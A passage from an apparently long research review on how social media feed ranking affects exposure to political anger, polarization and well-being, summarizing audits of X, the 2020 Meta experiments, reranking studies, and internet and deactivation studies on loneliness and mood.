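| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, as in the 2021 study, although liberal posts remained more common in both feeds. The largest change was in posts from news organizations, which fell by more than half. These are the kind of general source Sunstein had hoped people would keep encountering. Some of these differences come from posts that X adds to the ranked feed from accounts the user doesn't follow.

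During the 2024 presidential election, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used artificial accounts to test X. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts each saw more of the prominent voices on their own side than politically balanced accounts did. This shows that X tailored political content, but not how a chronological feed would have differed.

### Anger and hostility in the same person's two feeds

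Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked users themselves to judge the posts. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, covering the page so the person couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

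Each participant then saw all of their tweets, about 20, in random order. They rated the emotions of each tweet's author and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether its author was hostile toward political opponents, and how it made them feel about each side. Since the same person rated both sets, differences between people can't explain the results.

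The table gives the main differences in units of standard deviation, which measures how much the ratings varied within the chronological feed. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
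| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the ranked feed, 62 percent of the political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. Hostility toward opponents appeared in 46 percent and 38 percent, respectively. So ranking added to the large amount of anger people already received from accounts they had chosen to follow.

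Twitter's engagement-based ranking raised the share of political tweets from the other side from 11 to 16 percent, and the share from the reader's own side only from 48 to 50 percent, so it didn't create a filter bubble. This gives some support to the idea that social media expose people to their opponents in ways that make them think worse of those opponents.

Ranked tweets left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness and less of the other three emotions, because platforms test whether their rankers bring users back. Readers liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall, but liked the political ones less. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the service with the ranked feed, so for political tweets, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

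Stated preferences have weaknesses too. People may ask for civil discussion because it sounds respectable, and then find it dull. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and people don't normally stop to judge every tweet as they scroll. Readers may have seen anger in their opponents' tweets that wasn't there, but the overall pattern was the same when GPT-4, a language model, rated the tweets instead.

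The ratings measure how people felt about the other side immediately after reading a tweet. Those feelings might fade within minutes or accumulate over months, and an audit of content can't distinguish the two. Comparing the two feeds can also miss effects that ranking has on both. If politicians write angrier posts because ranking gives those posts more reach, as several European parties told Facebook, chronological feeds will contain them too. Ranking also affects which accounts people discover and follow, and therefore what appears in their chronological feeds. The chronological feed is a good counterfactual for changing one person's settings today, but not for a world in which platforms had never ranked posts.

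### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent, and −1 if the reader did not want more. They built an alternative feed from each person's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Its tweets expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in Twitter's ranked feed.

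But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Suppose a Democrat reads two equally insulting tweets, one about Republicans and one about Democrats, and says she wants more only of the first. Ranking by her stated preferences halves the hostility she sees, but all that remains is aimed at Republicans. The new feed also contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the new feed and Twitter's own in how readers felt about the two sides.

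This is roughly what Sunstein feared from the Daily Me. But users had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, and they might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. Milli and colleagues also tried putting the less hostile tweets first when several had the same score, which greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The result is promising but exploratory, because nobody used the new feed and people might not have kept reading it.

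### Users' values and the posts X promotes

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used a broader measure of what people want. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, matching the country's mix of ethnicity, gender and party. The study had four main steps:

1. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism, from a list that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed.
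2. A browser extension collected recent posts from the accounts they followed, along with their ranked "For You" feed.
3. A language model trained on human judgments labeled the values that each post expressed.
4. The researchers estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from a followed account would reach the ranked feed. They then compared that order of values with each participant's own.

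The comparison used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, among five of the 19 values, X favored posts about the security of society most, then tradition, protecting nature, concern for all people and caring. Someone who ranks those five values in the opposite order would have a correlation of −1 with X's order.

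Across all 19 values, the average correlation between users' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The average correlation with the values the ranking promoted was −0.15, which is weak, so the promoted values were more nearly unrelated to users' own values than opposed to them.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
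|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Epstein and colleagues think replies explain the mismatch. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply in order to argue. If a user argues with a post, the ranker predicts more replies to similar posts and shows the user more of those posts, which produces more arguments. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the table shows this isn't true of likes or reposts.

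Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded engagement, but under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and a repost counted twice as much as a like. If those weights still applied in 2024, replies would have supplied between half and two-thirds of the points from these three actions.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8 percent) were replies. They also observed the feeds without changing them, and acknowledge that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

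The difference between the parties is better supported, because it appeared again in a replication, where the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*) that X might have more right-wing content, or that the two parties' supporters might react differently to opponents, and declined to speculate further. A simpler explanation may be that the study appears to compare everyone with the same average pattern of promotion, which favors tradition and security, and Republicans tend to value these more. In that case, the gap could exist even if X treated both parties' supporters identically.

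X made no formal response. But Nikita Bier, its former head of product, replied on August 18, 2026 that the finding was "no longer true", because in July X had begun favoring replies to friends' posts. Bier said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, and a writer at Engadget had noticed no such improvement, though that was only one person's feed. Bier's reply is compatible with the study, which used feeds from almost two years earlier, and it supports the proposed mechanism because he also blamed angry replies.

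The research team has built a browser extension that reorders a user's feed by their stated values. Epstein warned that this could produce "value echo chambers", much the same risk that Milli and colleagues had found.

### How a ranking can learn from its most active users

Audits record a feed at one moment, so they can't show how the ranking came to favor certain posts. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) model this process in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, first released in October 2025. In their model, people come one at a time to a list of ten news stories. Each person clicks on one story and may then like or share it. The chance of clicking on a story depends on its position and on how well its politics match the reader's.

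Each action adds to the story's popularity, which determines its position for later readers. Two settings control how much an action adds. The reward for engagement, η, is the bonus for a like or share. Personalization, λ, determines how much the system ignores readers from other political groups (left, center or right).

| Reader | Click only | Click plus a like or share |
|---|---|---|
| In the same political group | 1 | 1 + η |
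| In another group | 1 − λ | (1 − λ)(1 + η) |

Suppose ten strongly left-wing readers click on a far-left story and five of them like it, while ten moderate readers click on a mildly left-wing story and three of them like it. If only clicks count, the stories tie at 10 points each. If each like adds η points and η is 100, the far-left story has 10 + (5 × 100) = 510 points and the mildly left-wing story has 310. The next moderate reader sees the far-left story higher up, so is more likely to click on it. This process differs from Sunstein's group polarization because nobody's opinions have changed.

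The first experiment tested the assumptions about behavior. In May and June 2025, 432 Americans chose from lists of stories about gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. All ten stories on a list covered the same event, and the order was random. Each step up the list made a click about 9 percent more likely, so the top story was roughly 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the bottom one, other things being equal. People preferred stories that matched their own views. About half of those with strong views liked or shared what they had read, compared with 30 to 40 percent of moderates and centrists.

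In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed as earlier participants responded. Some lists counted only clicks and were the same for everyone (λ = 0, η = 0). The others were fully personalized and strongly rewarded likes and shares (λ = 1, η = 100). D'Ignazi and colleagues ran three separate lists for each topic under each system, 24 in all, and each list received about 250 responses.

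Under the second system, left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme stories from their own side about 20 percent more often, mostly in place of centrist news. For right-leaning participants, the average position of far-right stories moved up from 7.7 to 3.2. Centrist participants didn't change significantly.

This is good evidence that the loop can occur with real people, but the effect may be a different size on social media platforms. A like or share counted as much as 101 clicks, participants had to choose a political story, and there were only three lists per topic under each system. The experiment also changed both settings at once. In simulations, personalization had the stronger effect, particularly on the gap between what left- and right-leaning readers clicked on. The baseline ranked stories by clicks rather than chronologically, and the study measured what people read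 but not whether their opinions changed.

### Which feed people say they prefer

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 percent preferred algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users, 44 percent preferred algorithmic feeds and 38 percent preferred chronological ones.

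Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. People who already like ranked feeds may also spend more time on them, or the difference may be largely one of age. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51 to 30 percent, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57 to 16 percent. The share of under-30s who preferred algorithmic feeds had risen from 38 percent in March 2023, so familiarity may have played some part.

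The answers also depend on how the question is asked. When YouGov asked about each system separately in 2023, 76 percent called chronological display a good idea and 48 percent said the same of algorithmic ordering, so some people must have approved of both. Usage isn't a clear guide to preference either. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 76 percent of the X users had been using the ranked feed beforehand, but X had made it the default.

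## Whether feeds change political attitudes, experiments from 2020 to 2026

A feed can show people more anger without changing what they think of one another, so researchers test for changes in attitude by running randomized experiments on feeds and surveying the participants. Most of these surveys measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 75 degrees and the other side 35 has a gap of 40 degrees.

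### Three experiments with Meta in 2020

Facebook's owner, Meta, ran three such experiments with outside academics around the 2020 presidential election, each lasting about three months. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the papers, and Meta couldn't block any results.

The first experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023). *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less incivility and more posts from moderate friends. Their views on issues and feelings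 about the parties did not become significantly more or less polarized.

The second experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users, removed reshared posts, which Facebook's data scientists had blamed for spreading misinformation. Princeton SPIA reports that users without reshares saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. Their polarization didn't change, but they knew less about current events, because more of the reshared material came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

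Nyhan and colleagues ran the third experiment, the most direct test of Pariser's claim that seeing mostly one's own side makes people more polarized. They cut the share of posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups in 23,377 Facebook users' feeds from 53.7 to 36.2 percent. These users saw an average of 92 such posts a day, compared with 143 in the control group. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent of the feed, and politically mixed sources filled most of the remaining space.

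The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. Their measure of affective polarization was precise enough to detect a change of about 0.02. People partly offset the change by reacting to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw.

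Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of effect. Politics and news took up little of most users' feeds, and people also get political information from television and friends. Opinions may be especially hard to change during a heated election. For ethical reasons, the experiment only reduced like-minded content, and adding more might have had a larger effect. The verdict on Pariser's claim is therefore "no effect" for a three-month change to adults' Facebook feeds. It is still unknown whether years in a like-minded feed had already polarized some of these people.

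### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

During the experiments, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The experiment that tested a chronological feed used the ranked feed as its control, so the control changed partway through.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate Facebook dataset to estimate how much the emergency measures mattered. They found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A considerable part of that difference may therefore have come from the emergency measures rather than Facebook's usual ranking. The two figures aren't directly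 comparable, because the studies defined untrustworthy content differently and covered different periods.

Meta had publicly announced that it was changing the algorithm. But Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that the researchers had not widely discussed the change, according to Courthouse News. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

The critique offers strong evidence about what people saw but weaker evidence about what they thought, since Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes. It means that the first experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that had less misinformation than usual, and an ordinary ranked feed might have given a different result. The emergency measures are less likely to explain the other two null results, because both groups in those experiments had ranked feeds and the measures presumably applied to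 both.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

The Meta experiments changed where posts came from or the order they appeared in, and the tone of the posts changed only as a side effect. In the like-minded experiment, for example, uncivil posts fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of what people saw. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, directly targeted hostile posts on X, without needing the platform's permission. They first released the study as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

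The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who installed a browser extension in the summer of 2024. Whenever they opened X, the extension sent their feed to a language model, which checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four counted as hostile. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

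After three days without changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for seven days. In one experiment it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91 percent. In the other it added hostile posts, raising exposure by 23 percent. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder.

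Both results only just reached statistical significance. The first effect could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, and the second from 0.2 to 4.8. This uncertainty may be why removing nearly all the hostile posts seemed to have about as large an effect as adding a few more. But the experiments support each other because they moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change to their experience of X, so not many can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

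Participants also felt angrier and sadder while scrolling when they saw more hostile posts, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended. The difference in warmth remained, and Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether it lasted longer.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues, whose comparison of X's two feeds appeared in the previous section, also tested whether the feeds changed people's opinions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because some participants had been using the chronological feed, the researchers could study people who switched ranking on, which Guess and colleagues could not.

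Among these roughly 1,200 people, switching to the ranked feed shifted views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2 percent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched were also more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents.

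Turning ranking off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues explain this by the accounts people follow:

1. The ranked feed shows users posts from conservative activists they don't follow.
2. Some users start following these activists. Among those who turned ranking on and shared their account names, 11.7 percent followed conservative accounts afterward, compared with 8.0 percent of those who didn't switch.
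3. These activists' posts keep appearing if the user turns ranking off, because the user now follows them.

To check the last step, the researchers looked at the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. These feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts for people who had turned ranking on than for people who hadn't.

The explanation is plausible, but the people who turned ranking on differed from those who turned it off. Participants who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the two groups may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to control what they read.

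If the explanation is right, it helps account for the Meta results. Facebook's users had used ranked feeds for years by 2020, so turning ranking off for three months could not undo the friendships and follows it had encouraged. But this can't fully explain the results for affective polarization, which did not change on X even when people turned ranking on. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

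### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test of alternative rankings, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for ranking methods that might improve how people treat each other, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. A browser extension applied them to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Each of the 9,386 participants got one of the five rankings or the platforms' usual feeds. The study ran for six months around the 2024 election, but the new rankings started between early September and late October. By the final survey in January, most people had used theirs for about three or four months.

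The table shows how each ranking compared with the platforms' own. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarization (standard deviations) | Time on X (minutes a day) | Good experiences reported (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | +0.15 | −0.025 |
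| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | +0.48* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a conservative backing a Democrat | −0.020 | +0.36* | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.51* | −0.010 |
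| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* | +0.19 | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | +0.32* (as reported) | −0.038* |

The overall fall in polarization is very small. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, which is encouraging, but they shared a control group. If that group became slightly more polarized for other reasons, all five would look effective.

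General trust in other people also rose. The new rankings had no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. The last result is surprising because one of the rankings added news.

The increase in time spent on X matters because it suggests that a platform could adopt a less divisive ranking without losing users' attention. Stray and colleagues report an increase of 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds, a day across all five rankings. But their tables give the same figure for the two bridging rankings alone, and a simple average of the five results is only about 0.13 minutes. One ranking, Diverse Approval, clearly reduced time on X. Time spent reportedly fell overall by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. These results suggest that some alternative rankings held people's attention on X, but not that alternatives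 generally do.

The measure of good experiences combined four questions, such as whether people had recently felt a meaningful connection with others on a platform or seen something there that was bad for the world. Scores fell most under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but both rankings showed people posts from accounts they hadn't chosen to follow, and news and challenges to one's beliefs can be unpleasant. Add News reduced polarization the most but had the worst effect on people's experience. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking reduced polarization almost as much with no significant drop in experience scores, which makes it the most promising of the five.

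The experiment also had practical limits. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although the treatment and control groups dropped out at similar rates. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, where participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms combined. Their phones still showed the usual feeds, so the effect might be larger if a platform changed its ranking on all devices.

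### What one or two degrees are worth

These studies report results in different units, which can be roughly converted. In Stray and colleagues' sample, one standard deviation of the thermometer gap was 35 degrees. The table also uses this figure to convert Nyhan and colleagues' result, although the standard deviation in their sample may have been different.

| Change to the feed | Effect on feelings about the parties | Approximate size in degrees |
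|---|---|---|
| Fewer like-minded sources, Facebook (Nyhan and colleagues) | Within 0.03 standard deviations of zero | At most 1, in either direction |
| Fewer hostile posts, X (Piccardi and colleagues) | Warmer toward the other party | 2.1 |
| More hostile posts, X (Piccardi and colleagues) | Colder toward the other party | 2.5 |
| Ranking turned on, X (Gauthier and colleagues) | None detected | About 0 |
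| Five alternative rankings, three platforms (Stray and colleagues) | Narrower gap between the parties | 1.5 |

The figures for Piccardi and colleagues cover only feelings toward the other party, while Stray and colleagues' figure also includes feelings toward one's own. If a feed ranking makes people 1 degree warmer toward the other party and 1 degree cooler toward their own, the gap between the two feelings narrows by 2 degrees, but the change on Piccardi's measure is only 1 degree.

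Stray and colleagues put the long-run growth of the American gap at about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades. A fall of 1.5 degrees therefore undoes two and a half years of growth:

1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5

Forty years at 0.6 degrees a year is 24 degrees, 16 times the new ranking's estimated effect of 1.5 degrees. The new ranking would reduce a 40-degree gap to 38.5 degrees, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 3 degrees.

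Stray and colleagues think users had probably finished adjusting by the end of the six months, in which case the 1.5-degree benefit would last as long as the ranking did but wouldn't grow. They compare it with a review of other attempts to reduce hostility between the parties, which found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees. Most of those attempts were single sessions, and according to the review, their effects were unlikely to last. A ranking can reach every user every day, so even a small effect might be worth having.

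### Leaving the platform altogether

Leaving a platform might change political attitudes more than changing its feed does. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left knew less about the news and became less polarized in their views on policy, but their feelings toward the other party didn't change significantly.

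A much larger experiment in 2020, part of the same project with Meta, had some users stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the presidential election. The effects on both kinds of polarization were close to zero. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving Facebook seemed to reduce support for Trump, as one would expect if platforms move opinion the way X's ranking did. But that result did not meet the significance threshold the experiment's researchers had set in advance.

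These experiments also took away friends' posts and useful news, so they can't isolate the effect of ranking. Still, if a few weeks on Facebook made people much more hostile toward the other party, a few weeks away should probably have reduced that hostility at least a little.

### Polarization among people who are seldom online

Population-wide trends are some of the best evidence that social media did not cause most of America's polarization. In 2017 Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro combined eight measures of polarization and compared age groups. Polarization had grown more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although the older group was much less likely to use the internet or social media. If social media use were the main cause, polarization should have grown most among the young.

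The same three economists later compared affective polarization in 12 wealthy democracies over four decades. It rose fastest in the United States and more slowly in five other countries, and it fell in the other six, including Britain and Germany. The internet spread through all 12, so it can't have been enough by itself to make polarization rise. The American trend also began long before Facebook.

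This is strong evidence against the claim that social media caused most of the increase, but they may still have caused some of it. Polarization fell in Germany, but it might have fallen further without social media. Social media may also do more harm in a country with two hostile parties than in one where several parties regularly govern together. The comparison by age is also limited, because social media can affect people who never use them. For example, a retired man with no internet connection may watch a television segment about an outrageous post, or vote for a politician who became famous by writing such posts.

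### Effects on publishers, politicians and networks

Experiments on individuals can't detect this kind of influence, because they change what some people see but not how everyone else behaves. Suppose a politician has a million followers and researchers give 5,000 of them a feed that hides insults. The politician's insults still reach the other 99.5 percent, so the politician has no reason to write differently. If the platform hid insults from everyone, the politician might stop writing them. The European parties that complained to Facebook described the same process in reverse. Any anger that ranking adds in this way also reaches chronological feeds, so comparing ranked and chronological feeds misses it.

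Someone whose hostility falls by a degree or two may also share fewer hostile posts, which would slightly improve their friends' feeds. Most of those friends aren't in the experiment, so nobody measures the change in them. If some are in the control group, they benefit too, which makes the treatment look less effective than it is.

X can also influence people who don't use it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo notes that only about 21 percent of American adults say they use X. But many journalists and politicians do, and they bring arguments from X into newspapers and parliaments.

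Stray and colleagues expect these indirect effects to make a platform-wide change more powerful than their experiment suggests. This is likely if publishers and politicians respond to a calmer ranking by becoming calmer. But they might instead imitate whatever the new ranking rewards. If it favors personal stories and compassion, for example, campaigns could attack their opponents through touching stories about victims.

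To measure such effects, researchers would need to compare whole populations, as Enikolopov and colleagues did with Russian cities that adopted VK earlier and later. A platform could introduce a new ranking in different countries at different times and track what politicians post as well as what users think. Comparing cities within one country would be easier but would miss part of the effect, because national politicians and newspapers reach all of them.

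## Forecasts about loneliness and mental health, 1998 to 2026

Licklider and Taylor forecast in 1968 that people would be happier once they chose whom to deal with by shared interests rather than distance. Thirty years later, a study of families who had just gone online suggested the opposite. *Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide*, a later article on a similar project, quotes one of the headlines about the study, "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". When the researchers surveyed the families again, most of the effects reported in the first study had disappeared.

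### The Internet Paradox and its follow-up

In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave Pittsburgh families a computer and internet access. They found the families through high school journalism programs and community organizations. They used software to record each person's internet use, and surveyed the families before and after about their social lives and moods.

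In *Internet Paradox* (1998), Kraut, Patterson and colleagues reported on 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, had smaller social circles, and became slightly lonelier and more depressed. The paradox was that they used the internet mainly to communicate, which usually benefits people.

The study compared heavier users with lighter ones and had no group without internet access. Surveying people twice helps rule out the possibility that heavy users were lonelier to begin with. But a teenager whose best friend moved away during the study might have become lonelier and also spent more time online.

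Kraut's team surveyed the families again in February 1998 and published the results in 2002 as *Internet Paradox Revisited*. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, a chapter based on that article, compare the two sets of results:

| Outcome | Heavier use, first 12 to 18 months | Heavier use, over two to three years |
|---|---|---|
| Social circles, local and distant | Smaller | No overall effect |
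| Communication with family | Less | No overall effect |
| Loneliness | More | More at first, then no effect |
| Depressive symptoms | More | More at first, then fewer |
| Stress | More | More |

The researchers thought the internet itself had changed. The number of Americans with home access more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so participants who could reach mostly strangers in the first year could later write to family and friends. Instant messaging had also spread, along with useful information on health, hobbies and local events. But the participants had also become more experienced at using the internet, and a study that follows the same people over time can't separate the two explanations. Nobody was sure why stress still rose, though Kraut suggested that for some people the internet was "just another thing on their to-do list" (Carnegie Mellon News, 2001).

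The team also surveyed a new group of 446 people, who had recently bought a computer or a television, three times between February 1998 and February 1999. Heavier internet users gained larger social circles, saw more of their friends and family in person, and reported more positive moods. They also felt slightly more stress and knew a little less about Pittsburgh.

This second study was meant to be a randomized experiment. The researchers offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers, but within six months 84 percent of the other half had gone online anyway, compared with 94 percent of those offered it. The difference was so small that the team went back to comparing heavier and lighter users. The good effects are therefore no better established than the bad ones reported in 1998.

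The averages also combined opposite results for outgoing people and introverts. Heavier use went with less loneliness and higher self-esteem among outgoing people, but with more loneliness and lower self-esteem among introverts. Kiesler and colleagues had considered whether the internet would most help people who already had good social lives or compensate those who didn't, and their results favored the first possibility. This counts against the hope that going online would help isolated people most, although patients and members of minorities have found company online that they lacked at home.

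If the 1998 result is read as a forecast that home internet use would make people lonelier, the best verdict is that it had no effect on loneliness. The association with depression changed direction, but without a randomized comparison that isn't enough to call the forecast reversed. For *Internet Use and Well-Being in Adolescence* (2002), Gross, Juvonen and Gable asked 130 California seventh graders about their internet use and mood on three evenings, and also found no relationship between time online and well-being.

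### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The deactivation experiments described in the previous section had the randomized comparison that Kraut's team failed to get, and they measured mood as well as politics. In the 2018 experiment, published in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, four weeks without Facebook improved an index of well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations.

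The 2020 experiments with Meta were about 20 times larger. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27 percent $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five additional weeks off the platform. Afterward, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

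The table shows the results alongside other figures that Allcott and colleagues use for comparison. The figures are only roughly comparable because the studies measured mood and mental health in different ways.

| Change | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 0.09 better |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 0.060 better |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 0.041 better |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020, women aged 18 to 24 | 0.111 better |
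| Facebook's arrival at American colleges, 2004–05 | 0.085 worse |
| Average psychological intervention, such as cognitive behavioral therapy | 0.27 better |
| Trend in distress among Americans aged 18 to 24, 2008 to 2022 | 0.37 worse |

An effect of 0.060 would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of mood. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change was equivalent to 3.8 percent of people moving one step up the scale, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result is less so because it no longer met the study's threshold for significance after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

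Seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week had found an average improvement of 0.11. Their results ranged from 0.02, in a study with 151 people, to 0.47, in one with 140. Samples that small can produce large effects by chance, so the newer, lower estimates are probably closer to the truth.

Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that those who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The Instagram experiment therefore compares using Instagram with using TikTok, YouTube and web browsers, not with spending time with friends. Fewer than one percent of the people invited finished the study, and those who did were willing to quit for $25 a week, so the sample probably leaves out heavy users who were unwilling to leave.

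A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. An average improvement of 0.06 could mean that everyone felt 0.06 better, or that one person in ten felt 0.6 better and the other nine felt no different. The result for young women on Instagram may be closer to the second case, since the effect on every other group was less than half as large and could have been zero. But the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. People who were already unhappy gained more than others from leaving Facebook in 2018, but not detectably more in 2020.

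These results are mild evidence against Licklider and Taylor's forecast of happiness, at least for the two platforms studied. They provide little evidence about the effects of being online in general. Of the experts surveyed around the start of 2010, 85 percent expected the internet as a whole to be good for their own relationships, and that broader forecast remains undecided.

### The dispute over adolescents

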